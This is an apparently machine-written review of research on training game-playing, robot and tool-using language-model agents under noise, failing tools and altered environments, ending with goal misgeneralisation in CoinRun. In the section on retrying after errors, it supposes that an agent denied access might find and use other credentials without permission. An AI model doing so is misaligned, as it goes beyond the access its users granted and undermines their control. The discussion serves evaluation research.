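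In a game with 1,000 states, a ghost that goes up or right with equal probability has $|S|\,p_{ij}=500$ for each move, so adding noise of 0.1 barely changes their probabilities. A forbidden jump starts at zero, and the same noise raises its probability to about 0.0001, but there are nearly a thousand such jumps, so these probabilities add up. Negative noise would make some probabilities negative, so the program presumably sets those probabilities to zero. If so, about 4% of moves break the game's rules at low noise and 17% at high noise. In Pac-Man this can make a ghost teleport, as MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* explains.

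Bono and colleagues compared two kinds of agent on the same noisy game. One had trained in that noisy game and the other in the version without noise. The agents learned by Q-learning or SARSA, two classic algorithms that keep a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. After every move, Q-learning adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

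Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and the step size $\alpha$ was 0.05. SARSA uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and was tested after every ten, and each published curve averages 500 agents.

On the hardest Pac-Man layout, the clean-trained agents beat the noise-trained ones at both noise levels. This held for both algorithms and both exploration methods, and the gap lasted to the end of training. In Pong and Breakout, the clean-trained agents did as well or better.

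The effect also appeared with changes that were part of the game's design. Pac-Man agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones. A similar test in Pong produced a smaller margin and is harder to interpret, because Bono and colleagues' main text and figure caption differ on which paddle the clean-trained agents practised against.

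Clean training sometimes gave worse results, as it did for one set of agents on the easiest Pac-Man layout. Bono and colleagues mention "several cases" but don't say how many of the 60 variants show the effect. They report the differences as highly significant, but each average covers 500 agents, so even a small difference would be highly significant.

### Whether the agents saw the same situations

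Bono and colleagues propose that the result depends on how far the two kinds of agent explore the same situations. They listed every pair of a state and an action and calculated three percentages: pairs that both agents tried, pairs that only the noise-trained agent tried ($P_L$), and pairs that only the clean-trained agent tried ($P_G$). The divergence between the agents is

$$D_{LG}=P_L+P_G$$

If both agents tried 90% of the pairs, the divergence is 10. The divergence was higher on average where the noise-trained agents won than where the clean-trained agents won. This makes sense, because an agent can't have learned what to do in a situation it has never met. Bono and colleagues compare such an agent to a tennis player who has never faced a smash.

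Bono and colleagues also report correlations that appear to contradict this. They define the reward gap as $R_{LG}=R_G-R_L$, the clean-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's. Suppose the clean-trained agent wins by 20 points in a game with a divergence of 5 and loses by 20 in a game with a divergence of 40. The gap falls as the divergence rises, so the correlation between them is negative. The reported correlations are positive, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. Taken literally, this means clean training did relatively better when the agents explored different situations.

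The definition and the two numbers are the same in the 2024 preprint and the published version. The simplest explanation is that someone subtracted the rewards in the opposite order when calculating the correlations. Both results could also be correct, for example if the clean-trained agents' lead grew with divergence in most games but they lost in a few games with very high divergence. We can't tell from the published numbers which explanation is right.

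Even with the expected sign, correlations of this size would leave most of the variation unexplained. Overlap in the situations the two agents encountered could explain why the noise-trained agent loses its advantage, but not, by itself, why the clean-trained agent does better.

### Learning from too few games

One likely reason is that an agent learns less from each attempt at a noisy game. Suppose an agent can take a left route worth 10 points or a right route worth 8. In the noisy version, a ghost lands on the agent 30% of the time on either route, and when that happens the agent scores nothing. The left route is still better, averaging 7 points against 5.6.

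An agent that tries each route once without noise always learns to go left. With noise, it sometimes meets the ghost only on the left and learns to go right. If agents that meet the ghost on both routes choose at random, about a quarter of noise-trained agents choose the worse route. As a group, noise-trained agents average 6.6 points in the noisy game, compared with 7 for agents trained without noise.

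With more attempts, the noise-trained agents would stop making this mistake, but the clean-trained agents can't correct theirs if noise changes which route is best. If the ghost can never reach the right-hand route, going right earns 8 points every time and going left still averages 7, yet clean-trained agents keep going left however long they practise.

It follows that the indoor-training effect can't survive unlimited learning. Let $J_\delta(\pi)$ be a policy's average return in the noisy game, and let $\pi^*_\delta$ be the best policy for that game. By definition,

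$$J_\delta(\pi^*_\delta)\ \ge\ J_\delta(\pi_{\text{clean}})$$

for any policy $\pi_{\text{clean}}$ that comes out of clean training. In a game with fixed probabilities, Q-learning eventually finds the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually reduces its step size. A clean-trained agent can therefore win only if the noise-trained agent hasn't finished learning. The difference between the two is

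$$J_\delta(\pi_{\text{clean}})-J_\delta(\pi_{\text{noisy}})=\underbrace{\big[J_\delta(\pi^*_\delta)-J_\delta(\pi_{\text{noisy}})\big]}_{\text{loss from unfinished learning}}-\underbrace{\big[J_\delta(\pi^*_\delta)-J_\delta(\pi_{\text{clean}})\big]}_{\text{loss after clean training}}$$

The second loss includes both the clean-trained agent's own unfinished learning and the cost of having practised in the wrong conditions.

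Bono and colleagues' agents were probably far from the limit. A board with ten squares for Pac-Man, ten for a ghost and five pellets has 3,200 states, so with four actions the table has 12,800 entries. A thousand games of 20 moves would update each entry fewer than twice on average. The step size also stayed fixed, so every lucky or unlucky game kept shifting the estimates. A reward curve that has levelled off doesn't show that an agent has found the best policy. Training both kinds of agent for much longer would test whether the gap closes.

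The effect may still matter in practice, because all training is limited. A developer with a fixed budget has to weigh the harm from training in noise against the harm from training in conditions that differ from those the agent will face in use, and either harm can be greater.

### Deep networks and desktop software

The effect might differ in deep reinforcement learning, because a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, whereas a table treats every state separately. In a supplement to the preprint, Bono and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man tests with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, training 50 agents per result for 10,000 episodes. They describe the outcome as consistent with their main findings, but they provide only reward curves, without numerical scores or significance tests. The main paper still lists deep reinforcement learning as an open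 question.

No independent group seems to have replicated the effect. The nearest parallel comes from agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained such an agent with and without interruptions such as pop-ups, notifications and windows that take the focus. It used both online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from its own successes and failures as it works, and supervised learning on successful attempts that a search had found beforehand. The table shows the share of 300 tasks that each version completed in at least one of eight attempts.

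| Training | Clean test | Test with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, interrupted | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| Supervised learning, clean | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| Supervised learning, interrupted | 29.0% | 29.0% |

With reinforcement learning, clean training gave better results on both tests, leading by 13 tasks in the clean test and by six under interruptions, though the six-task lead could be chance. Zhou and colleagues tested with kinds of interruption they had kept out of training, whereas Bono and colleagues' noise-trained agents had practised with the same noise as in the test, so this is not a replication of Bono and colleagues' result.

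Interruptions during supervised training did much less harm than interruptions during reinforcement learning. That fits the idea that noise interferes with learning, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. In reinforcement learning, when a pop-up ruins a good attempt, the failure counts against every action in it. The supervised method discards failed attempts, so the model never learns from them.

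### Starting clean and adding noise later

If noise does most of its harm early in learning, one remedy is to start with little or none and add more as the agent improves. OpenAI's automatic range expansion does this with simulator settings. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that language models trained to use tools under scheduled noise also improved in tests without noise.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested training with and without such a schedule. They started from a model that had already learned to control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and trained it further by reinforcement learning in simulation. Their method minimises

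$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{Jac}}+\beta\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{Smooth}}$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss. The second penalises the model if a small change in the image would greatly change the probability of its action, and the third penalises large changes in its actions from one update to the next. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties.

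The version with a curriculum also adjusts the noise on the images and actions during training, using an upper and a lower success threshold much as OpenAI's method does. At intervals the program measures the success rate $p$ and updates a running average, $\bar p\leftarrow\gamma p+(1-\gamma)\bar p$. It compares this average with the thresholds, so that one lucky test is less likely to raise the noise. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the average is 60%, a test score of 90% raises the average only to 66%.

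The table compares both versions with RIPT-VLA, an earlier reinforcement learning method without the two penalties.

| Perturbation in the test | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA, no curriculum | RobustVLA, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images altered (average of five kinds) | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Noise on actions (average of three strengths) | 51% | 55% | 55% |
| Rotated images and weak action noise together | 78% | 79% | 82% |

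The curriculum made almost no difference when only the images or only the actions were noisy. When both were noisy, it raised success by about three percentage points, but the gain came entirely from one of the four groups of tasks. Success in that group, which tests handling different objects, rose from 68% to 82%, while the average across the other three was the same with or without the curriculum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a curriculum helps models adapt gradually to difficult conditions. This is plausible, but a gain in one group of tasks is weak evidence for it.

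A gradual schedule is not always enough, either. In *ENVS*, the training program added no interruptions to tasks the agent almost always failed, and up to five interruptions to tasks it completed at least half the time. Reinforcement learning with interruptions still did worse than reinforcement learning without them.

Zhang and colleagues also found that continued training under noise can make a policy worse. They took a trained model and trained it further on new tasks with rotated images and moderate action noise. Performance declined during this training with RIPT-VLA, but with RobustVLA, success rose by 8 percentage points on one task and 16 on another. RobustVLA's smoothness penalty may have helped by limiting how far a few unlucky attempts could change the model's behaviour.

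### Retraining under stronger pushes

Training an agent under the conditions it will be tested in doesn't guarantee that it will perform well. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026), a language model wrote programs that define what a robot observes and how training rewards it. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep its balance while sideways pushes of 150 to 400 newtons hit it every 75 steps. The robot succeeded if it stayed up for 500 steps and was on average less than 10 cm out of place.

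Jaswal and colleagues used the best programs from the search to train new policies under harder conditions, five times per condition. They did the same for a robot arm that had to follow a moving target.

| Change in both training and test | Success before the change | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes twice as strong | 50.3% | 17.8% |
| More frequent pushes | 50.3% | 10.3% |
| Target moves faster | 53.9% | 45.1% |
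| Target follows a larger path | 53.9% | 29.9% |

The four-legged robot failed more than 80% of the time under strong pushes, even after retraining with them. Some of these pushes may be too strong for any policy to withstand. The search had also chosen the observations and rewards for normal pushes, and the amount of training stayed the same although the task was harder.

The drop from 50.3% to 17.8% doesn't show that the harsh training did harm, because Jaswal and colleagues don't report how a policy trained with normal pushes performs under doubled ones. That policy might have done better, as in the indoor-training effect, or worse.

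## Language-model agents trained with failing tools and unclear users

A language-model agent depends on users and software tools, and both can be unreliable. A user may leave out a travel date or change their mind halfway through the task. Two tools may have the same name, a tool's description may be wrong, or a search may never return a result.

To build AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues looked for failures that developers of agent software had reported. In one, a user's misspelling ended up in the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed. In another, a tool's description gave "1h ago" as the default start time, so agents sent that value, which the tool couldn't interpret. In a third, the program froze because two servers offered tools with the same name.

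The benchmark applies 22 perturbations to 199 tasks, each with a known correct answer. Not every perturbation suits every task, so there are 3,522 perturbed versions.

| Kind of perturbation | Varieties | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text | 4 | "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" | Under 5 points |
| Confusing extra tools | 6 | A second tool with the right name and the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
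| Misleading labels | 6 | A tool with "Budget" in its name that costs more | About 40 points |
| Runtime errors | 6 | The first call times out | About 30 points |

The small loss for noisy text averages the effects of typing errors and harmless rewording. Typing errors alone lowered the 21 models' scores by between 3 and 13 points.

The loss for misleading labels may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Scores fell most on tasks where the correct tool had an abbreviated name. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 10 to 16 points on three of the varieties without abbreviations, but an average of 33 across all six. In the published example, a user asks for the type of a gene mutation, and the agent can call either `mutation_type.find` or `mut_type.find`. Only the abbreviated one counts as correct, although the user doesn't ask for a cheap or fast tool.

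Larger models were not reliably more robust. Runtime errors lowered the accuracy of LoopTool, a model trained to call tools, by 30 points in its 8-billion-parameter version and 40 points in its 32-billion-parameter version. The larger version had a higher clean score, but its accuracy after an error fell to 38%, below the smaller version's 42%.

### Training on altered examples

ToolRL-DR, the method Zhou and colleagues used to train their model on perturbed data, applies domain randomisation to text and tool lists. It takes an existing reinforcement learning recipe and replaces its roughly 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones, using 16 of the 22 perturbations (all except the runtime errors). The reward depends on whether the model names the right tool and gives it the right parameters.

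Average accuracy across all the perturbed tests rose from 40.4% with clean training to 46.3% with perturbed training, while accuracy on the clean tests stayed about the same. A second model, trained on a roughly even mix of clean and perturbed examples, reached 46.1%. The drop in accuracy from misleading labels shrank from 45 points to 33, but the drop from extra tools didn't change.

The loss from the held-out runtime errors fell by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that perturbed training made the model more persistent. Comparison with two other versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model suggests a further explanation.

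| Version of the model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 61% | 37% |
| Supervised training on clean examples | 60% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 64% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning on perturbed examples | 64% | 41% |

Training on clean examples made the model worse at recovering from errors. After supervised training to imitate correct answers, it almost never recovered. Reinforcement learning on clean examples did less damage but still left it worse at recovering than before training. More than half of perturbed training's advantage over clean training therefore comes from avoiding this damage. Perturbed training raised the original model's accuracy by about 4 points both on clean examples and after errors, so errors still lowered accuracy by about as much as before.

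The individual failures show more directly what changed. There were 1,194 tests with runtime errors, six for each of the 199 tasks.

| What the model did after the error | Clean-trained | Perturbed-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Made a correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Made a wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| Made no call | 380 | 240 |

The perturbed-trained model made a second call in 140 more tests than the clean-trained model. About 47% of the clean-trained model's second calls were correct. At that rate, 140 extra calls would have added about 66 correct answers, but the actual gain was 106. Most of the improvement seems to come from persistence, and the rest from slightly better choices. Some of the apparent persistence may be tidier formatting, because the scoring program counts unreadable calls as missing.

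Training on one kind of perturbation helped less with misleading labels than with other new kinds. Training on only noisy text and extra tools raised accuracy on misleading labels from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%.

### When a retry is the wrong response

After a runtime error, the model gets full credit for calling the correct tool again and no credit for giving up. The same rule applies to all six errors, though in real use they require different responses.

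| Error | Would the same call work again? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The call timed out | Often | Check whether the first call took effect, then retry |
| Too many requests | Only after a pause | Wait |
| Invalid or expired credentials | Not until someone renews them | Tell the user |
| Internal server error | Often | Retry a few times |
| Unreadable reply | Sometimes | Retry, then look for another tool |
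| Reply in an unexpected format | Probably not | Look for another tool, or report the fault |

In one test, the agent looks up the capital of Brazil, and retrying is harmless. In another, it adds a lunch with friends to a calendar. If the call timed out after the calendar had saved the entry, a retry could add the lunch twice. Retrying a bank transfer in the same situation could send the money twice.

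The access-denied error is the clearest case where persistence is wrong. It means the provider rejected the credentials, so repeating the call achieves nothing in practice and may lock the account. An agent might also look for other credentials and use them without permission, which is much worse than leaving the task unfinished. Zhou and colleagues allow only one further response, so they didn't measure whether perturbed training makes such unauthorized use more likely. On their scoring, a model that has learned to ignore refusals could look the same as one that has learned to recover.

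### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

*Learning to Act under Noise* describes NoisyAgent, a training method for longer tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated user and makes several tool calls. Another language model adds noise, which can make the user vague, inconsistent or long-winded. It can also make tool calls fail or return results that are cut short, contain errors or include irrelevant details. The underlying task stays the same and remains solvable.

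The method builds on group-relative reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same task many times, here 64. The training program then scores each attempt relative to the others:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

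NoisyAgent makes some attempts noisy and calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for the clean and noisy ones. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, and one of four noisy attempts does.

| Attempt | Score with one group | Score with separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1.00 | −0.58 |

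With a single group, a sensible attempt that fails because of a broken tool gets the same penalty as a careless attempt with working tools. With separate groups, the penalty is a third as large, and success despite a broken tool counts three times as much as an ordinary success. This reduces the problem that may have affected the desktop agents trained with pop-ups, where good actions were penalized because of bad luck.

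Training starts without noise. For each kind of noise, the program compares success rates on the same tasks:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success}\mid\text{clean})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{noisy})$$

When $\Delta$ falls below 0.05, the program makes that noise more severe and applies it to more attempts, up to half of them. For example, the noise increases if the agent succeeds in 60% of clean attempts and 57% of noisy ones. Like any robustness drop, $\Delta$ can be small simply because the agent rarely succeeds even without noise. An agent that completes only 3% of clean attempts always falls below the threshold, however badly the noise affects it.

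The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed across six areas, including retail, airlines and food delivery. The two training methods use the same underlying algorithm.

| Training | 8B model, clean test | 8B model, noisy test | 32B model, clean test | 32B model, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Clean | 28.6 | 22.1 | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

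NoisyAgent scored 4 to 5 points higher than clean training in the noisy tests. It also scored slightly higher in the clean tests, in every area and at both model sizes.

The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench, and eight of NoisyAgent's twelve authors also worked on that benchmark. NoisyAgent and AgentNoiseBench both divide noise into user noise and tool noise. The noisy tests are therefore better evidence of robustness to familiar kinds of noise than to kinds left out of training. The clean tests don't have this problem.

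The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter, using the smaller model and the food delivery tasks.

| Version | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Fixed noise level, no schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Training with noise in every attempt improved the model only slightly. Even in the noisy test, it did worse than a model trained without noise, much like the game players in the indoor-training effect. The schedule mattered far less, adding 1.5 points in the noisy test. The comparison with all-noisy training can't isolate the effect of separate scoring, because without clean attempts there are no separate groups to score.

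NoisyAgent also reduced the number of tool calls. In noisy retail tasks, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model made an average of 13.9 calls per task, the clean-trained one 13.7 and the noise-trained one 11.4. ToolRL-DR, by contrast, made its model call tools again more often after an error. The two results are compatible if the noise-trained agent retries when it needs to and makes fewer unnecessary calls elsewhere, but the totals don't show which calls it dropped. The noise-trained agent's written output was also about twice as long, in both clean and noisy tasks, which offsets some of the savings from making fewer calls.

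### Why a 10% failure rate did harm

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips within a budget, using tools that search for transport, accommodation and other details. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning an error indicating that the tool was unavailable. They then tested every version of the model with tools that always worked.

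Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference to the test results. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final success rate was clearly lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model received too few rewards to learn from because so many attempts failed.

A 10% failure rate per call affects far more than 10% of attempts. If each call fails with probability $q$ and an attempt has $n$ calls, the share of attempts with at least one failure is

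$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The successful demonstrations that prepared the model for this training averaged 9.2 tool calls. With that many calls, a 5% failure rate per call affects about 38% of attempts, and a 10% rate affects about 62%. NoisyAgent adds noise to at most half of attempts.

| | ToolRL-DR | NoisyAgent | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed share of training | All, or about half | At most half of attempts | About 38% or 62% of attempts |
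| Length of task | One tool call | A conversation with several calls | About nine calls |
| Effect on clean tests | None measurable | Slight improvement | Little at 5%, harmful at 10% |
| Effect on perturbed tests | Improvement | Improvement | Not tested |

ToolRL-DR may have been able to perturb every example safely because its tasks are short. A reworded description or an extra tool still leaves the correct call available, and the model is rewarded immediately. In a long task, an early failure can ruin the later steps, so too much noise leaves few successful attempts to learn from.

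Wu and colleagues also scored disturbed and undisturbed attempts together and kept the failure rate constant. They didn't test their models with failing tools, so the model trained with a 10% failure rate may have been better at handling errors despite its lower score with working tools. Training with noise seems to work when most attempts still give the model a fair chance to succeed, but no experiment has varied task length, noise and scoring separately.

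### Errors that look like answers

Perturbations also affect much more capable models. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, without training any of them. It used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across ordinary software applications. Each task had 12 altered versions. Each version changed either the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier work or the tool descriptions by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing an error.

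Every model did worse on the altered tasks. The average score fell from its clean level by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. GPT-5.6-Sol lost about 6% and 13%, respectively. High clean scores didn't guarantee robustness. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score, 88.0, but dropped to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went only from 84.0 to 80.3. Small differences between models mean little with 25 tasks per benchmark, but the gap between the two DeepSeek models on the altered tasks is large.

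The most damaging change on Toolathlon was leaving information out of the user's request. The agent can still succeed by asking a simulated user, who supplies the missing detail.

False tool descriptions hurt performance more than missing tools did, at least for Hunyuan-3-High, the model that Xu and colleagues examined in most detail. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the model's success rate by 21 points, compared with about 5 for removing a tool and 4 for adding a fake one. In one case, a file reader was falsely described as able to open only certain types of file. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a false description produces no error message. The comparison is rough because each group had only 19 to 23 cases and the groups involved different tasks.

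Xu and colleagues also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on an altered one. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. Its most common mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. This audit includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often the model noticed a problem and recovered.

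In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated obvious errors from hidden ones more systematically. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks with planned failures at particular steps. An obvious failure returns an error message, while a hidden one returns a normal-looking reply with a wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can happen once or persist. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two models completed with the standard prompt and with one that warned of possible failures.

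| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 76 | 71 | 69 |
| Error message, once | 49 | 76 | 60 | 65 |
| Error message, permanent | 27 | 40 | 30 | 43 |
| Wrong value, once | 6 | 28 | 7 | 43 |
| Wrong value, permanent | 6 | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Without a warning, both models almost always failed when a tool returned a wrong value. Permanent errors were much harder than temporary ones, because retrying the tool doesn't fix them. Zhu and colleagues found that recovery from failures improved far more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion did.

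They conclude that neither larger models nor better prompts solve the problem. But the warning let Sonnet cope with one-off error messages almost as well as with no errors, and it raised Gemini's score on one-off wrong values from 7% to 43%. The models evidently had some ability to detect and handle failures but didn't use it by default. Training under perturbation might get them to use it without a warning.

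### Prompts that simulate stress

Some prompts tell a model that it is exhausted, under severe time pressure or about to lose its job. Like the warning in ToolMaze, such a prompt changes what the model reads at test time, not its parameters, tools or available computing power. A different answer therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the wording, not that it has become tired or has learned to work under stress.

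A fair test would also need a control prompt of the same length with an irrelevant story. In AgentPerturb, redundant information was the most damaging type of change on APEX-Agents, so a long story about the model having a very bad week might lower its score just by adding extra text.

To train a model on such prompts, developers would have to put them into many episodes and update the model based on its results. None of the three training methods described above does this.

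Rate limits are a closer counterpart to simulated fatigue. If a provider allows 60 calls a minute, each call uses part of the allowance, which recovers while the agent waits. An agent could learn to pace itself under such a limit. AgentRobustBench includes a rate-limit error, but the test program returns it after the first call whatever the agent has done, so the agent gains nothing by making fewer calls.

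### Rewarding an agent for stopping

Sometimes no retry or alternative tool will work, and the agent should stop and explain why. ToolMaze's simplest tasks have only one route to the answer, and when a tool on that route fails permanently, Zhu and colleagues count a graceful stop as success. In AgentRobustBench, by contrast, stopping after an error always counts as failure.

An agent trained on a rule like AgentRobustBench's has no reason to stop. Suppose a successful retry earns 1 point, a failed retry costs $c$, and an accurate report that the task is blocked earns $s$. If a retry succeeds with probability $p$, it is worth more than stopping only when

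$$p>\frac{s+c}{1+c}$$

If $s$ and $c$ are both zero, retrying is worthwhile at any chance of success. With $s=0.3$ and $c=0.2$, it is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds about 42%. The agent would then retry after a typical timeout but report expired credentials.

The three training methods give an agent little opportunity to learn this distinction. ToolRL-DR rewards correct calls and leaves runtime errors out of training. NoisyAgent keeps every task solvable so that the rewards stay reliable, and Wu and colleagues checked that their travel requests had solutions. An agent may even learn the wrong lesson from Wu and colleagues' error message, which describes the tool as unavailable even though each failure is independent and an immediate retry usually works. An agent that learns to ignore the message will do well in training but badly when a tool really is unavailable.

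Adding impossible tasks to training would help only if the reward also depended on whether the agent's report was accurate. If every report of failure earned points, the agent could earn them by giving up on difficult tasks it could have solved. The clean-trained model in AgentRobustBench did something similar without such a reward, often telling the user to try again later when it was allowed to make a second call.

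## Where trained robustness stops

Perturbed training makes a policy rely less on the features that vary, because relying on them lowers reward. The policy can still depend completely on anything that stays constant during training. For example, an agent that trains only on solvable tasks has no incentive to learn when to stop.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a loading door. Engineers randomise the floor friction, the lighting and the robot's load, but the door is at the north end of every simulated warehouse. A policy that heads for the door and a policy that heads north then behave identically. In general, the difference in average return between two rules A and B is

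$$J(A)-J(B)=q\,d$$

where $q$ is the share of training episodes in which the rules earn different returns, and $d$ is the average difference in those episodes. Randomising friction more widely leaves $q$ at zero, whereas moving the door in a few warehouses makes it positive.

When $q$ is zero, the result depends on which rule the network learns more easily. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features or give more frequent rewards than the intended goal.

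Robustness does sometimes extend to new conditions. A robot that Exarchos and colleagues trained with varied leg lengths also coped with soft floors, and other policies handled some motor faults and tool errors that were absent from their training. This is plausibly because the new conditions called for much the same behaviour as the familiar ones.

### Worse at easier games

A policy that fails a harder test may have learned the wrong rule, or the test may be too hard for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by making most of their tests easier. They altered Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player, and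 in Space Invaders, they moved the protective shields sideways by one to three pixels. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced the suite of altered games with 50 variations of 16 games, and it has since grown to more than 220 variations.

A trained Pong agent can fail when the game is made easier. The computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents use this guide to position their own paddle. In one variation, the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball is as easy to return as before, but the agent can no longer use the opponent's paddle to locate it.

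All the agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, which make memorised sequences of moves unreliable. Sticky actions don't stop an agent from relying on the opponent's paddle, because the paddle still follows the ball just as closely.

Blüml and colleagues tested the frozen agents on variations of 17 games, and every type of agent did worse overall. They also recruited about 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134) to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and then a variation of it for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned directly from the screen, lost more than half its performance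 in 10 of the 15 games.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues chose variations that most agents played badly and that they expected people to play well. People also had 15 minutes to learn each variation, whereas the agents couldn't learn. Because people all played the original first, some of their improvement may come from practice. These differences don't explain why an agent would do worse once the cars have stopped.

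Despite its large losses, IMPALA's average on the variations stayed above the level of expert human players, because its original scores were so high.

Some agents received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture, so colour changes barely affected them. Most gameplay changes still hurt their performance. The best of these agents, which used decision trees to choose actions, kept its performance loss under 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

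### Reaching the wrong goal competently

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can handle levels they haven't seen. A program generates as many levels as the researchers need, with widely varying layouts and difficulty, but the agent always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right.

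Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels with PPO and then put the coin in random places. The agents had learned to move right, so they still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate alone can be misleading. In a later test in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.1% of randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.5%. The trained agent made no effort to reach the coin and continued past it, so its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

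Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels, so $q$ in the formula above was small but no longer zero. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents skipped it, and larger shares reduced this further. The incentive to change was tiny, because if running right collects about 55% of randomly placed coins by accident, it misses the coin in only 45% of that 2% of levels, which lowers the average reward by less than 1%.

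In domain randomisation, the kind of variety matters more than the amount. The agent didn't learn to seek the coin from a hundred thousand different layouts, because the coin was at the end of the level in all of them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

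A little variety doesn't always work, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers scattered it over a small region near the corner, the agents still relied on location, and they stopped only when the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner is still a good way to start looking for cheese that is always nearby.

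Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of ability. They define it as low reward in the new environment combined with behaviour that looks goal-directed:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the agent's path. The left side is the probability of that path for an agent pursuing a goal, averaged over the possible goals. The right side is the path's probability averaged over all policies, with or without a goal. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a calculated probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was about 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals, which makes it impractical for large tasks.

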